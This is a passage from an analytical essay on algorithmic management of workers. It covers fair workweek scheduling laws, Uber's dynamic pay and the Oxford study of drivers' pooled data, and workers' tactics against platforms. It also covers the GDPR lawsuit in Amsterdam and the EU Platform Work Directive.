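| A change of shift timing in the past month | 65% | −6 to −7 points |
| A cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | No clear effect |
| An on-call shift in the past month | 24% | No clear effect |

The results for notice and clopenings held up under every method the researchers tried, but the result for timing was weaker. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and only about 1.1% of people who saw one contributed data. The survey asked whether any late changes had happened in the past month, not how many, so it could miss a fall from four to one.

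The lack of a clear effect on cancellations is surprising, because the laws require employers to pay workers for cancelled shifts. Many employers may not be complying. An earlier survey of 1,781 workers, which Schneider and Harknett review, found that workers covered by the laws received pay for cancelled shifts at about the same rate as workers who weren't. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, most workers whose managers sent them home early didn't get the compensation the law required.

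Under these laws, workers don't have to appeal the schedule itself, but someone still has to make employers pay. Schneider and colleagues explain that most enforcement relies on complaints, so workers have to know their rights and dare to report their employer. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York City, which has won large public settlements, but by only about 5 in Philadelphia. This suggests that enforcement matters, though the study didn't measure enforcement directly.

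Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* describes an earlier evaluation that compared 1,942 surveys from Seattle with 15,747 from similar cities. The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 11 points, although almost half still had less. Schneider and Harknett add that the share reporting good sleep also rose by 11 points, and that the share in material hardship fell by 10. The researchers had little data from before the law, so they couldn't check whether trends in Seattle already differed from those in the other cities.

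A newer study of 1,478 retail workers in California found larger effects from Los Angeles' 2023 law, including a 17-point fall in cancelled shifts, but the margins of error were wide. Kwon and Raman used shift records from three large retailers and found that workers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles got longer notice of their shifts. They found no change in how consistent employees' days and start times were, which fits laws that regulate late scheduling.

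### Retailers' objections

Maurer (2026) reports in *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability* that employers have long argued that the laws raise labour costs and could force them to cut wages, benefits or hiring. Schneider and colleagues found no cuts in wages or benefits. They estimated that usual hours fell by about 0.4 a week, too small a drop to distinguish from no change.

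Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, found no effect on employment in New York City's fast-food restaurants. The result would be the same if employers ignored the law, but that is less likely because the city's schedules improved more than those anywhere else in the 2026 study.

Other results are less favourable. The economist Aaron Yelowitz estimated that four of the laws raised part-time work by 9 points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. Schneider and Harknett object that he had to guess which workers the laws covered, partly by assuming that people worked in the city where they lived. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller, so this objection doesn't refute his finding. But his method can be biased when laws start at different times, and Kwon and Raman saw no rise in part-time work at the three retailers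 they studied.

Kwon and Raman found a 12% fall in new hiring in Philadelphia. This could be an unwanted effect of the law or an intended one, since employers must offer extra hours to existing staff before they recruit. A study in Oregon found no overall change in employment, but some of its estimates showed small gains for men and losses for women. One suggested reason is that managers thought men would be easier to schedule under the law.

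None of the nine studies in Schneider and Harknett's review has profits or the cost of compliance as a main outcome, so the retailers' claim about cost remains largely untested. The evidence doesn't show that the laws have lowered workers' wages.

The loss of flexibility is a stronger objection. According to an opinion article in The Hill, employees in San Francisco complained that they could no longer pick up last-minute shifts, and businesses restricted staff from changing their own schedules. A charge for late changes can discourage changes that workers want as well as those they don't. Lawmakers can exempt changes that a worker agrees to, but Equitable Growth reports that managers often entice workers to accept a change and then regard it as completely voluntary.

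## Uber's pay-setting and the drivers who audited it

Fair workweek laws set a fixed payment for late schedule changes, so a shop assistant can work out what her employer owes her. Uber drivers could once check their pay similarly, because the company published a rate per mile and per minute. Uber now computes a separate offer for each trip, and drivers in Britain had to pool their records to find out how their pay had changed.

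### From a published rate to an offer

When Uber started in the UK, it based fares on distance and duration and kept a fixed commission of 20%, which it later raised to 25%. A driver who knew the fare could work out the split, and if Uber charged the passenger more, the driver earned more too.

Uber separated the passenger's price from the driver's pay in stages. By 2017 it was quoting some American passengers a price in advance while still paying drivers by distance, and a Californian driver had sued over the difference, according to Fortune (2017). In 2022 it also began quoting upfront fares to drivers in some American cities. In Britain, it introduced a system called dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The two amounts now vary independently, and Uber keeps the difference.

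Before accepting a trip, a driver in the United States sees the pay on offer and, in most markets, the pickup and drop-off points and the estimated travel time, according to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026). Uber's *All new Upfront Fares* tells drivers that the offer can depend on the time to the pickup, the time to the destination and demand at the destination. Drivers don't see how much each factor counted or what the passenger is paying. In Britain, Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers about the price.

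Uber told drivers in *More choice on trip requests* that it would stop posting rates because they would see each fare before accepting, and that they could not switch back. Drivers do benefit from knowing more about a trip before they commit to it, and passengers get a firm price. A variable fee also lets Uber pay more for a trip with a long pickup, which few drivers would otherwise want.

### One trip on three evenings

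Suppose a driver takes passengers on the same six-mile, 20-minute trip on three evenings. Under an invented rate card of £2 plus £1.50 a mile and 25p a minute, the fare would be £16, of which Uber would keep £4 and the driver £12. She considers anything above £11 worth her time.

Under variable pricing, the three evenings might look like this:

| Evening | Passenger pays | Driver is offered | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
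|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £16.00 | £12.00 | £4.00 | 25% |
| Friday | £24.00 | £13.20 | £10.80 | 45% |
| Sunday | £12.00 | £11.40 | £0.60 | 5% |
| Total | £52.00 | £36.60 | £15.40 | 29.6% |

She accepts all three offers and likes Friday's best, although Uber keeps the most that evening. With a fixed 25% commission on the same fares, she would have earned £39 over the three evenings instead of £36.60, including £18 on Friday and £9 on Sunday.

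The three percentages still average exactly 25%, but Uber kept almost 30% of the money. The two figures differ because the average gives a £12 fare as much weight as a £24 fare. A company can therefore truthfully say that its average percentage cut per trip has not changed, even as its share of the total rises.

### How the drivers pooled their records

The main evidence from Britain is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study by computer scientists at Oxford. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, which also supported the Amsterdam drivers. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to send Uber data access requests on their behalf, and 258 volunteered the results. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

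A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, and nothing in them linked a payment to a particular trip, so the researchers matched the two by time stamp. They checked what the data fields meant with drivers and against Uber's guidance and drivers' weekly statements. To protect privacy, staff first processed the files on a laptop at Worker Info Exchange's offices, and the researchers received data without names.

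Fifteen drivers also attended a session that helped the researchers decide what to measure. The drivers wanted to know about monthly pay, unpaid waiting and Uber's cut, and whether accepting or refusing offers made a difference. The researchers then compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

### Hourly pay and waiting time

The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that drivers' working time includes the time they spend logged in and available. Uber still pays only for the drive to the pickup and the trip. Binns and colleagues therefore calculated hourly pay both with and without waiting time, adjusting for inflation but without deducting fuel, insurance or repairs.

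| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting for offers | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows divide the same pay by different numbers of hours. Comparing them suggests that the paid share of drivers' logged-in time fell from about 60% to about 53%. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

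Dynamic pricing may not have caused the longer waits. Drivers at the session blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. An extra waiting driver costs Uber almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner, but leaves less work for the others. The study could not separate the effect of the new pay system from those of changes in the number of drivers, passenger demand or traffic.

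The waiting time may also be overstated. According to Uber's American report, many drivers keep competing apps open at once. If British drivers do the same, they were also waiting for a competitor during some of the hours they spent waiting for Uber. Most of the smaller fall, of 3%, could disappear if the study had used the main consumer price index to adjust for inflation, because the Retail Prices Index it used was running about two points higher.

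### Uber's share of the fare

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average share per trip stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still received 75% or more of the fare on average.

An Uber spokesman had already said that press reports of Uber taking very high cuts were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The average in the study supports him. But, as in the three-evening example, Uber's average share per trip can stay stable while its share of the total money changes.

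Binns and colleagues estimated that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. They mention no adjustment for inflation for this figure, and British prices rose by about a fifth between the middles of the two periods, which could explain more than half of the increase. The earlier period also includes 2020, when the commission in the drivers' data was still 20%. The researchers could not use the year in between because a field in Uber's files stopped showing the passenger's fare.

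They also found that passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less on trips where Uber took a higher share. They concluded that drivers are worse off taking the more expensive trips. But sorting trips by Uber's share would produce this pattern even if fares and pay were unrelated, because a high share means a high fare, low pay or both. The finding does show that a higher fare no longer guarantees higher pay.

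### Inequality and predictability

The researchers compared pay for the 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before the change and the year after. Counting waiting time, hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers say this drop was larger than the one across all drivers. That doesn't match the figures in the table above, perhaps because they adjusted only one set for inflation.

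The 93 drivers whose pay fell and the 21 whose pay rose had earned similar amounts before dynamic pricing. They diverged afterward partly because the researchers sorted them by whether their pay had risen or fallen, and some drivers would have had a better year than others even with a fixed rate card. The more important result is that pay fell for more than four in five of the drivers.

The researchers tested how predictable pay was by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in another year. The model used more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it did worse. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The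 researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience much less useful.

Other scores in the same table cast doubt on this. A model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old pay patterns useless, these models should have failed too. The −54 may partly reflect something odd in the 2022 data, such as the change in Uber's files that year. Models trained on 2023 also predicted 2024 well, so pay still follows learnable patterns, although a driver doesn't have a pool of trips and 60 variables to learn them from.

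The sample covers only 258 of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, is somewhat younger than the workforce, and may overrepresent drivers who already had a grievance against the company. The study gives good evidence that the fixed split has gone and that most of these drivers earned less per hour, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused the drop.

### Why an appeal does not fit

The driver on the three evenings has little she can appeal, because Friday's offer contained no error, Uber paid what it had promised, and she had accepted the offer. One driver who complained about the gap between his pay and the passenger's fare said Uber told him, "you saw the upfront price, you took it".

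An appeal can still work when a trip turns out differently from the offer. Uber says it raises the fare if unexpected traffic makes a trip much longer, and a driver who doesn't get the increase can point to the route and the time taken. But such an appeal only enforces the original offer. Even a reviewer with unlimited time would find nothing wrong with Friday's £13.20 unless a rule set the share a driver should get.

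Drivers can refuse an offer, and Uber says there is no penalty. But refusing doesn't restore the old split or make up for unpaid waiting time. Drivers at the Oxford session also suspected that refusals led to fewer offers, so some felt pressure to accept any offer.

The loss is visible only when someone compares thousands of trips across drivers and from before and after the change. Several other projects also pool workers' data. Binns and colleagues describe FairFare, which collects American drivers' trip records to estimate the companies' share of fares. They also describe the Shipt Calculator, which workers for the delivery company Shipt used to share pay data. The calculator's developers found that a new pay algorithm had raised some workers' pay and lowered others'. Hestia Labs provides tools that help groups, including Uber drivers, make data access requests together.

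Drivers can use pooled data to see what happened, but the data doesn't give them the power to make a company change its practices. The data is also expensive to obtain. Platforms often respond to requests only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and someone must then store years of sensitive location records safely.

### The claim over dynamic pay

Worker Info Exchange's international foundation is using the pooled data to sue Uber. It sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), and filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026. According to the court register's summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the action covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in Britain, the Netherlands,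 Belgium, Germany, France, Poland or Romania.

The foundation argues that Uber sets pay and allocates trips through solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. It also alleges that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and that it sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training, delete the data involved and compensate drivers.

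In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber's price calculations counted as automated decisions, which should help the foundation. But Uber can still argue that its contracts with drivers make the automation necessary, since no human could price every trip in time. The foundation can reply that Uber managed for years with a published rate.

Damages may be harder to win. Article 22 restricts automation but does not prohibit low pay, and software can apply a fixed rate card as automatically as it computes a variable offer. The foundation will have to persuade the court that drivers would have earned more if Uber had followed the law.

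It commissioned its estimate from the economics consultancy Oxera, which found that 66.7% of the British drivers in the data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Netherlands, 48% had lost income, by an average of €7,508 a year. In real terms, the affected drivers' hourly pay fell by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. These averages leave out drivers who didn't lose money, who make up more than half of the Dutch sample. The figures are preliminary, and the data again come from people who chose to request their records.

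The investment firm Innsworth Capital is funding the case, so drivers pay nothing if they lose. If they win and Uber doesn't have to cover the funder's fee, Innsworth will take up to 25% of their compensation, or 22.5% for union members, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). The court must still decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers before it considers the merits.

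### Laws that show drivers the fare

Legislators can require companies to disclose information that drivers now have to reconstruct. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75 requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. According to Binns and colleagues, FairFare's findings influenced the law, so pooled data can lead to new rules even when no one receives back pay. New York and Chicago also publish data on ride-hailing trips.

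Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers in Britain its average share of fares for each week. Unlike the Oxford researchers, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and some outside fees before calculating this share. Drivers can more easily notice a gradual rise in Uber's cut from a weekly figure, but they can't tell which trips it came from. They could if each trip's receipt showed both what the passenger paid and what the driver received, and the researchers would not have had to match payments by time stamp.

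Disclosure would let drivers compare companies and let a union use the figures in bargaining, but it wouldn't by itself give drivers a larger share. Even a driver who saw the full split of every fare wouldn't know whether Uber would have offered someone else more for the same trip.

### Whether offers depend on a driver's past

Many drivers suspect that Uber learns how little each of them will accept and bases its offers on that. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned that an algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver would take. Toh added that there was no evidence Uber was doing this, but that the company's secrecy made it impossible to check.

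The suspicion grew in February 2024, when Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". He said the aim was to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". A spokesperson said he had been talking about drivers' preferences, and that it was "categorically false" that Uber set individual prices from a driver's personal data (Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*). Uber's 2026 American report says its dynamic pricing uses "aggregated, anonymized trip patterns". Uber's *Pricing Principles* separately pledges not to personalise prices, but the pledge mentions only consumers.

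Uber's denial and the drivers' suspicion could both be partly right. Suppose Uber prices a trip at £10 for whoever takes it. One nearby driver usually refuses anything below £12, and another accepts £10. If Uber sends the trip to the second driver because the first would probably refuse, it hasn't changed the price for either. But over a year the less selective driver will receive more of the low-paid trips and earn less per trip. Khosrowshahi's remark about targeting trips and Uber's explanation that he meant preferences both fit this kind of matching.

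The Oxford study can't settle whether Uber pays less to drivers who accept offers more readily. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing was introduced had accepted slightly more offers than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if it did. But a driver who accepts more offers also spends less time waiting, which could raise hourly pay even if each trip paid less.

Drivers could run a simple test themselves. Uber's Trip Radar feature shows the same request to several drivers at once, so two drivers parked side by side could compare their offers. Their pickup times would be almost identical, so there would be fewer innocent reasons for a difference in pay. Many such comparisons, between drivers with very different acceptance histories, would show whether selective drivers were regularly offered more for the same trip.

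An independent expert could get a clearer answer by rerunning Uber's pricing software on the same trips while changing only the driver's history. If the offers stayed the same, Uber's denial would be correct for that software. The expert would also need to examine the matching system, using a record of every offer Uber made, including those that drivers refused. A court or data protection authority could order such an audit while keeping the code confidential, or Uber could volunteer for one.

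## Workers who game or refuse the system

An Uber driver who thinks an offer is too low has no error to appeal, but she can refuse the trip or try to make the software raise the price. Other workers use these tactics because complaining is useless or risky. In 2018, couriers in Chongqing who worked for Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, said they could lose their accounts for complaining in chat groups. They went on strike instead, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers in China strike over pay cuts* (2018). Some workers game a system because it pays, and would do so even with a good appeals process.

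### Logging off at the airport

Uber and Lyft add a surcharge to fares when too few drivers are available. In May 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C., told a local television station that they created such shortages on purpose. They all turned off their apps about five minutes before a plane landed, then logged back in to collect the surcharge once it had risen to $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). They said their pay no longer covered their expenses. Salon (2019) reported that drivers elsewhere in the country soon described the same tactic.

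Lyft said it took allegations of fraud seriously and could deactivate drivers for it. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards. About two weeks later, Schröder, Storch and colleagues began recording Uber's price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas for *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020). Fares at Reagan National still spiked repeatedly in the evening, and the spikes did not follow the number of seats on arriving planes.

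The researchers found similar price spikes in Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, among other places. They think drivers probably caused these too, but they had no data on who was online, and prices alone can't show that anyone coordinated.

Schröder and colleagues also modelled the choice facing two drivers who expect between one and two passengers. A driver who logs off risks losing the only passenger to the other driver. If passengers are plentiful, a driver earns more by logging off whatever the other driver does, and if they are scarce, both drivers stay online. In between, a driver earns more by logging off only if the other driver does too. The tactic is also riskier when passengers readily give up on an expensive ride, so the researchers recommend better public transport and shared rides. A cap on the surcharge followed the first reports from the airport. They consider such a cap ineffective,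 but it does limit how much extra each passenger can pay.

### Declining low offers together

When a courier for the American delivery company DoorDash declined an order, the app offered it to another courier for slightly more. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two couriers in Pennsylvania, noticed this and started the Facebook group #DeclineNow in October 2019. The group urges couriers to refuse any delivery paying less than $7. The lowest offers at the time were about $3. The group had 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

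To see when this works, suppose ten couriers can each make two deliveries an hour, but customers place only 12 orders an hour. The app offers each order at $4 and raises the offer to $7 if couriers refuse. Couriers who accept $4 get first pick of orders.

| Couriers who accept $4 | Hourly pay of each courier who accepts $4 | Hourly pay of each courier who holds out for $7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $8.40 |
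| 1 | $8.00 | $7.78 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $7.00 |
| 3 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 6 | $8.00 | $0 |
| 10 | $4.80 | – |

If all ten couriers hold out, each earns $8.40, and none gains by giving in, which would pay $8. But once one courier accepts $4 an order, the other nine share ten orders and earn $7.78 each, so any of them would do better by accepting too. Each courier who gives in leaves less work for those still holding out, and once all ten have accepted, they earn $4.80 each. On a busy evening with 20 orders an hour, there is enough work for everyone, and a courier who holds out earns $14 whatever the others do.

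New couriers are the most likely to accept low offers. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that companies attract new couriers with bonuses and that these couriers don't know about the plan to decline low offers. #DeclineNow's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and one courier said the group publicly humiliated people who disagreed. Some of the dissenters had reasonable objections, since costs and order volume differ between cities.

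DoorDash says couriers are free to refuse orders, but that coordinated refusals slow deliveries, which hurts customers. Couriers who accept at least 70% of offers and meet other criteria get rewards, including priority for new orders. DoorDash also shows only part of a large tip before a courier accepts. KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* reports that the company told NPR many couriers would otherwise keep declining deliveries. Hiding part of the tip makes it harder for couriers to judge an offer, but helps customers who tip little get their food.

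Members of #DeclineNow say they have raised pay, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure this. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a small test in which couriers who chose their orders made $21.15 an hour before expenses, while those who accepted everything made $12.41. The test suggests that selective couriers earn more, but it doesn't show that the group raised DoorDash's rates, because other couriers may have delivered the rejected orders for low pay. According to KQED, couriers later reported offers of only $2, so the campaign doesn't seem to have raised the minimum permanently.

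### False deliveries and borrowed accounts

In June 2021 a Chinese courier surnamed Yang opened a Meituan account, accepted 253 orders and marked them as collected and delivered without making the deliveries. The app accepted his taps on the screen as proof of delivery and credited him with 1,200 yuan, less than 5 yuan an order. He left the money in the account and posted about what he had done as a protest against Meituan's "tyrannical clauses", according to China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers take action against low pay and “tyrannical” policies* (2021). Any customers whose meals never came lost time waiting for them. Meituan's response is not known.

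Another Meituan courier, Zhuang Zhenhua, delivered a meal on time, but a glitch recorded it as late and he automatically lost half his earnings, Seow and Zhang (2021) reported for the news agency AFP. Errors in delivery records can therefore help or hurt a courier, and a platform that can't detect 253 false deliveries shouldn't treat its own data as conclusive evidence that a delivery was late.

People who manipulate accounts usually do it for money rather than in protest. Some rent out their accounts, which means the customer doesn't know who is driving or delivering. Glovo's facial recognition checks in Italy were meant to stop this.

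### Late-delivery penalties in China

The Chongqing strike of May 2018 lasted two days and involved more than a hundred couriers. Meituan had cut the time allowed for a delivery from 40 minutes to 36 and raised its fines for lateness. A new version of the app also penalised couriers for refusing orders, even when the route made it almost impossible to deliver on time, so they could not simply decline bad offers as #DeclineNow's members later did. Late fines took 7% to 15% of couriers' monthly income, according to an industry white paper cited by iChongqing. Some couriers ran red lights to avoid the fines, which put other people at risk.

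Strikes, like refusals, can fail when other workers take the orders. When couriers in Shanwei stopped work in 2023, Meituan reportedly brought in others from nearby cities and paid them 10 yuan an order, about twice the usual rate. TechNode's *Meituan riders strike in southern China over falling incomes* (2023) could not confirm this. Organisers take a much greater risk. In 2021 the authorities detained the head of an unofficial couriers' union, according to Radio Free Asia's *Food Delivery App Riders Take Action in China After Leader 'Disappears'* (2021).

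The Chinese government demanded better treatment of couriers in 2021, but more than a dozen of them told AFP that little had changed. Meituan began replacing fines for some couriers in 2022 and for freelance couriers in one city in December 2024. Strikes continued, including one in Sichuan in March 2025, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025).

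In November 2026 China's official trade union federation announced that 18 delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms had signed agreements on their work rules and algorithms. *骑手超时罚款退场！* (赵, 2026), an article in National Business Daily, reports that the agreements cover more than 25 million workers and that Meituan and its competitor Taobao Flash Sale have abolished late fines. Some agreements also improve workers' recourse. The ride-hailing company T3 must answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours, and the parcel company ZTO will check for malicious complaints.

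Meituan's replacement for fines works like points on a driving licence. Couriers lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones, and those with too few must take training or stop receiving orders for a time. One courier told China Daily that she would feel less rushed. Another worried about her pay, because the system doesn't give priority to couriers with low scores. Couriers would also find it harder to prove that they had lost orders than that they had been fined.

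Waiting at red lights makes some deliveries late. Since 31 July 2026, Meituan's app in Suzhou has paused the delivery countdown during these waits, which gives couriers less reason to run the lights. By 25 August, their red-light violations had fallen by 27.5% and their accident rate by 12.4%, according to *East China province steps up efforts to make life safer, better* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. These figures cover less than four weeks and come without a comparison from other cities.

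It is hard to say how much the strikes contributed to these changes. The agreements address complaints that strikers had made since 2018, but regulators had also put pressure on the platforms, and the official unions negotiated the final terms. An economist quoted by 赵 said that platforms had carried out some earlier reforms poorly and without enough supervision. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) reports that the labour ministry also published draft national rules in October 2026 that would limit algorithmic decision-making.

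### Small evasions in call centres

Workers who can't strike or refuse tasks may still find small ways to avoid monitoring, as Amazon's warehouse workers do. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people in 2022 and early 2023. Twenty-two worked in British call centres for BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece, some in other roles such as content moderation. Their employers tracked toilet breaks, the length of calls and the time between them.

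A BT worker said most of her colleagues turned their computers' cameras away. A worker in Greece described people who faked keyboard and mouse activity while away from their desks. These tricks gave workers a rest but did not change their targets. One BT worker said targets had risen from about 10 to as many as 16. The worker in Greece said nobody dared to question being measured. League tables made colleagues compete, and workers who knew one another only through an app found it hard to organise.

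Many interviewees thought managers mattered more than the software. A lenient supervisor might ignore a break that ran two minutes over, while a strict one would enforce every figure. One BT worker said someone senior in human resources had admitted that managers who wanted to get rid of an employee would find a way through the system. If so, workers who evade the system take a risk even when their manager tolerates it, because the next manager could use the same records to dismiss them.

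Dencik and colleagues recruited many interviewees through unions and personal contacts, so the study can't show how common evasion is. But it suggests that a right to have a human check the software's output gives workers little protection if that same person is using the figures against them.

### Why measures get worse and platforms keep secrets

Short calls may be a reasonable sign that a call-centre adviser knows the products, until a bonus or a job depends on call length. Advisers can then improve their figures by hurrying customers off the phone, which shortens the average call but may mean that more customers have to ring again. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. At BT, a supervisor or adviser who listened carefully to customers could look worse than a colleague who didn't, and one interviewee said that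 BT had managed out an older colleague who listened carefully.

Platforms have a reasonable argument for keeping some rules secret. If five cancelled trips trigger a fraud check, a fraudster who knows this will stop at four. But secrecy did not prevent the log-offs at Reagan National or #DeclineNow. The airport drivers knew the flight times and could watch the fares, and Levy and Kanelopoulos noticed how offers changed after a refusal.

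*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) tested disclosure in a simulation of 500 drivers in Manhattan. An AI model made each driver's decisions, aiming to maximise that driver's income. The platform sometimes offered to pay idle drivers to move to another area. When drivers received a plain-language explanation of the rules, the share of these offers they declined fell from about 80% to 25%.

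The effect of disclosure on profit depended on how the platform decided where to send drivers. When it sent them to areas where it had just lost customers, disclosure cut its profit by 3.7%. Drivers had been declining its paid offers and then moving to those areas anyway, but once they understood the rules, they accepted the offers. When the platform used a forecast of demand instead, disclosure left its profit unchanged. The AI drivers had no memory and did not plan together, so the simulation provides little evidence about coordinated log-offs. It also didn't test fraud checks, for which the case for secrecy is strongest.

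Outside simulations, Meituan has explained its rules for orders, prices and penalties to couriers in 11 rounds of disclosure, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). It is unknown whether couriers then gamed the rules more.

Workers can usually contest a decision without the information that would most help a fraudster. A platform can show a courier accused of lateness her recorded delivery times without revealing how it detects bots. Publishing a rule is also fairly safe if workers can meet it only by doing the job well. If they can meet it another way, the company can often change the rule. For example, Wang and Fielbaum cite a theoretical study in which a minimum price removed drivers' incentive to log off and wait for fares to rise.

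### What gaming achieves

Drivers who gamed the system at Reagan National could collect a higher fare within minutes, whereas successful deactivation appeals in Washington State often took months. But gaming doesn't get a driver an explanation or a corrected record, and it sets no precedent that others can use. The company can also stop it from working by changing its software.

Workers who game the system can lose the right to appeal. Lyft described the airport log-offs as possible fraud, and Uber's agreement in Washington State excludes deactivations for fraud from its appeals process. Stricter fraud checks can also flag people who did nothing wrong.

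## The European Union's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who work through apps a right to have a platform's decisions explained, reviewed and, in some cases, corrected. Couriers can sometimes raise their pay by holding out for better offers, but this doesn't make a platform explain or reverse a decision.

The directive's best-known rule concerns employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The separate chapter on algorithmic management applies whatever the worker's status. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the directive into force through national laws.

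### What platforms owe workers before any dispute

Platforms may not use automated systems to process certain data about the people who work for them:

- their emotional or psychological state
- their private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives
- anything collected while they are neither working nor offering to work
- data used to predict whether they will join a union, bargain or strike
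- data used to infer traits such as ethnicity, migration status, health, political opinions or sexual orientation
- biometric data used to identify them by searching a database

Under the directive, a European platform can't use software to search couriers' private chats for complaints about pay. It may track a courier's location between deliveries while she is logged in and available, but not after she logs off. The biometric ban seems to let platforms check a courier's selfie against her own stored photograph, which they do to detect rented accounts, though the GDPR still applies to such checks. None of the directive's data bans would have stopped Deliveroo's ranking in Italy, because a missed work session is ordinary performance data.

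The Directive requires a platform to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which monitoring and decision systems it uses. The platform must disclose the main parameters, their relative importance, and its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. It must do so again before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. The Uber and Ola drivers went to court for similar information. The Directive also covers decisions about the pricing of individual jobs, so Uber would have to tell drivers which factors most affect the prices it offers them, though it would not have to pay them any particular share of the fare.

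At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions have affected workers, and must involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. An honest evaluation at Deliveroo should have found that riders who went on strike lost access to good hours.

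Under the Directive, the platform itself evaluates its own automated decisions. In Italy, Foodinho's expert report relied on a database search that could find only deactivations involving staff. Like California's SB 947, the Directive doesn't require companies to recheck a random sample of decisions or to count how many their reviewers overturn.

### Decisions that a person must take

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make any other equally harmful decision. The rule has no exception for emergencies, so a platform that wants to suspend a driver at 3 a.m. after a report of assault needs someone on duty.

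The number of staff needed to approve suspensions depends on how long they spend on each case. Foodinho's software blocked accounts 53,861 times in 2022. If every block counted as a suspension and a person spent three minutes on each, the work would take about 2,700 hours a year, or one and a half full-time jobs. At half an hour each, it would take about 15 full-time jobs. The Directive doesn't specify how much time is enough. It requires the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects those staff from dismissal for doing their job. It doesn't clearly require the same of the person who approves a suspension.

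The Directive's rights to an explanation and a review cover any decision that an automated system has "taken or supported", so a human's token approval would help the platform less than it does under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Amsterdam drivers had to argue over whether Uber's risk team had really made the decisions, whereas a courier relying on the Directive only has to show that software contributed to them.

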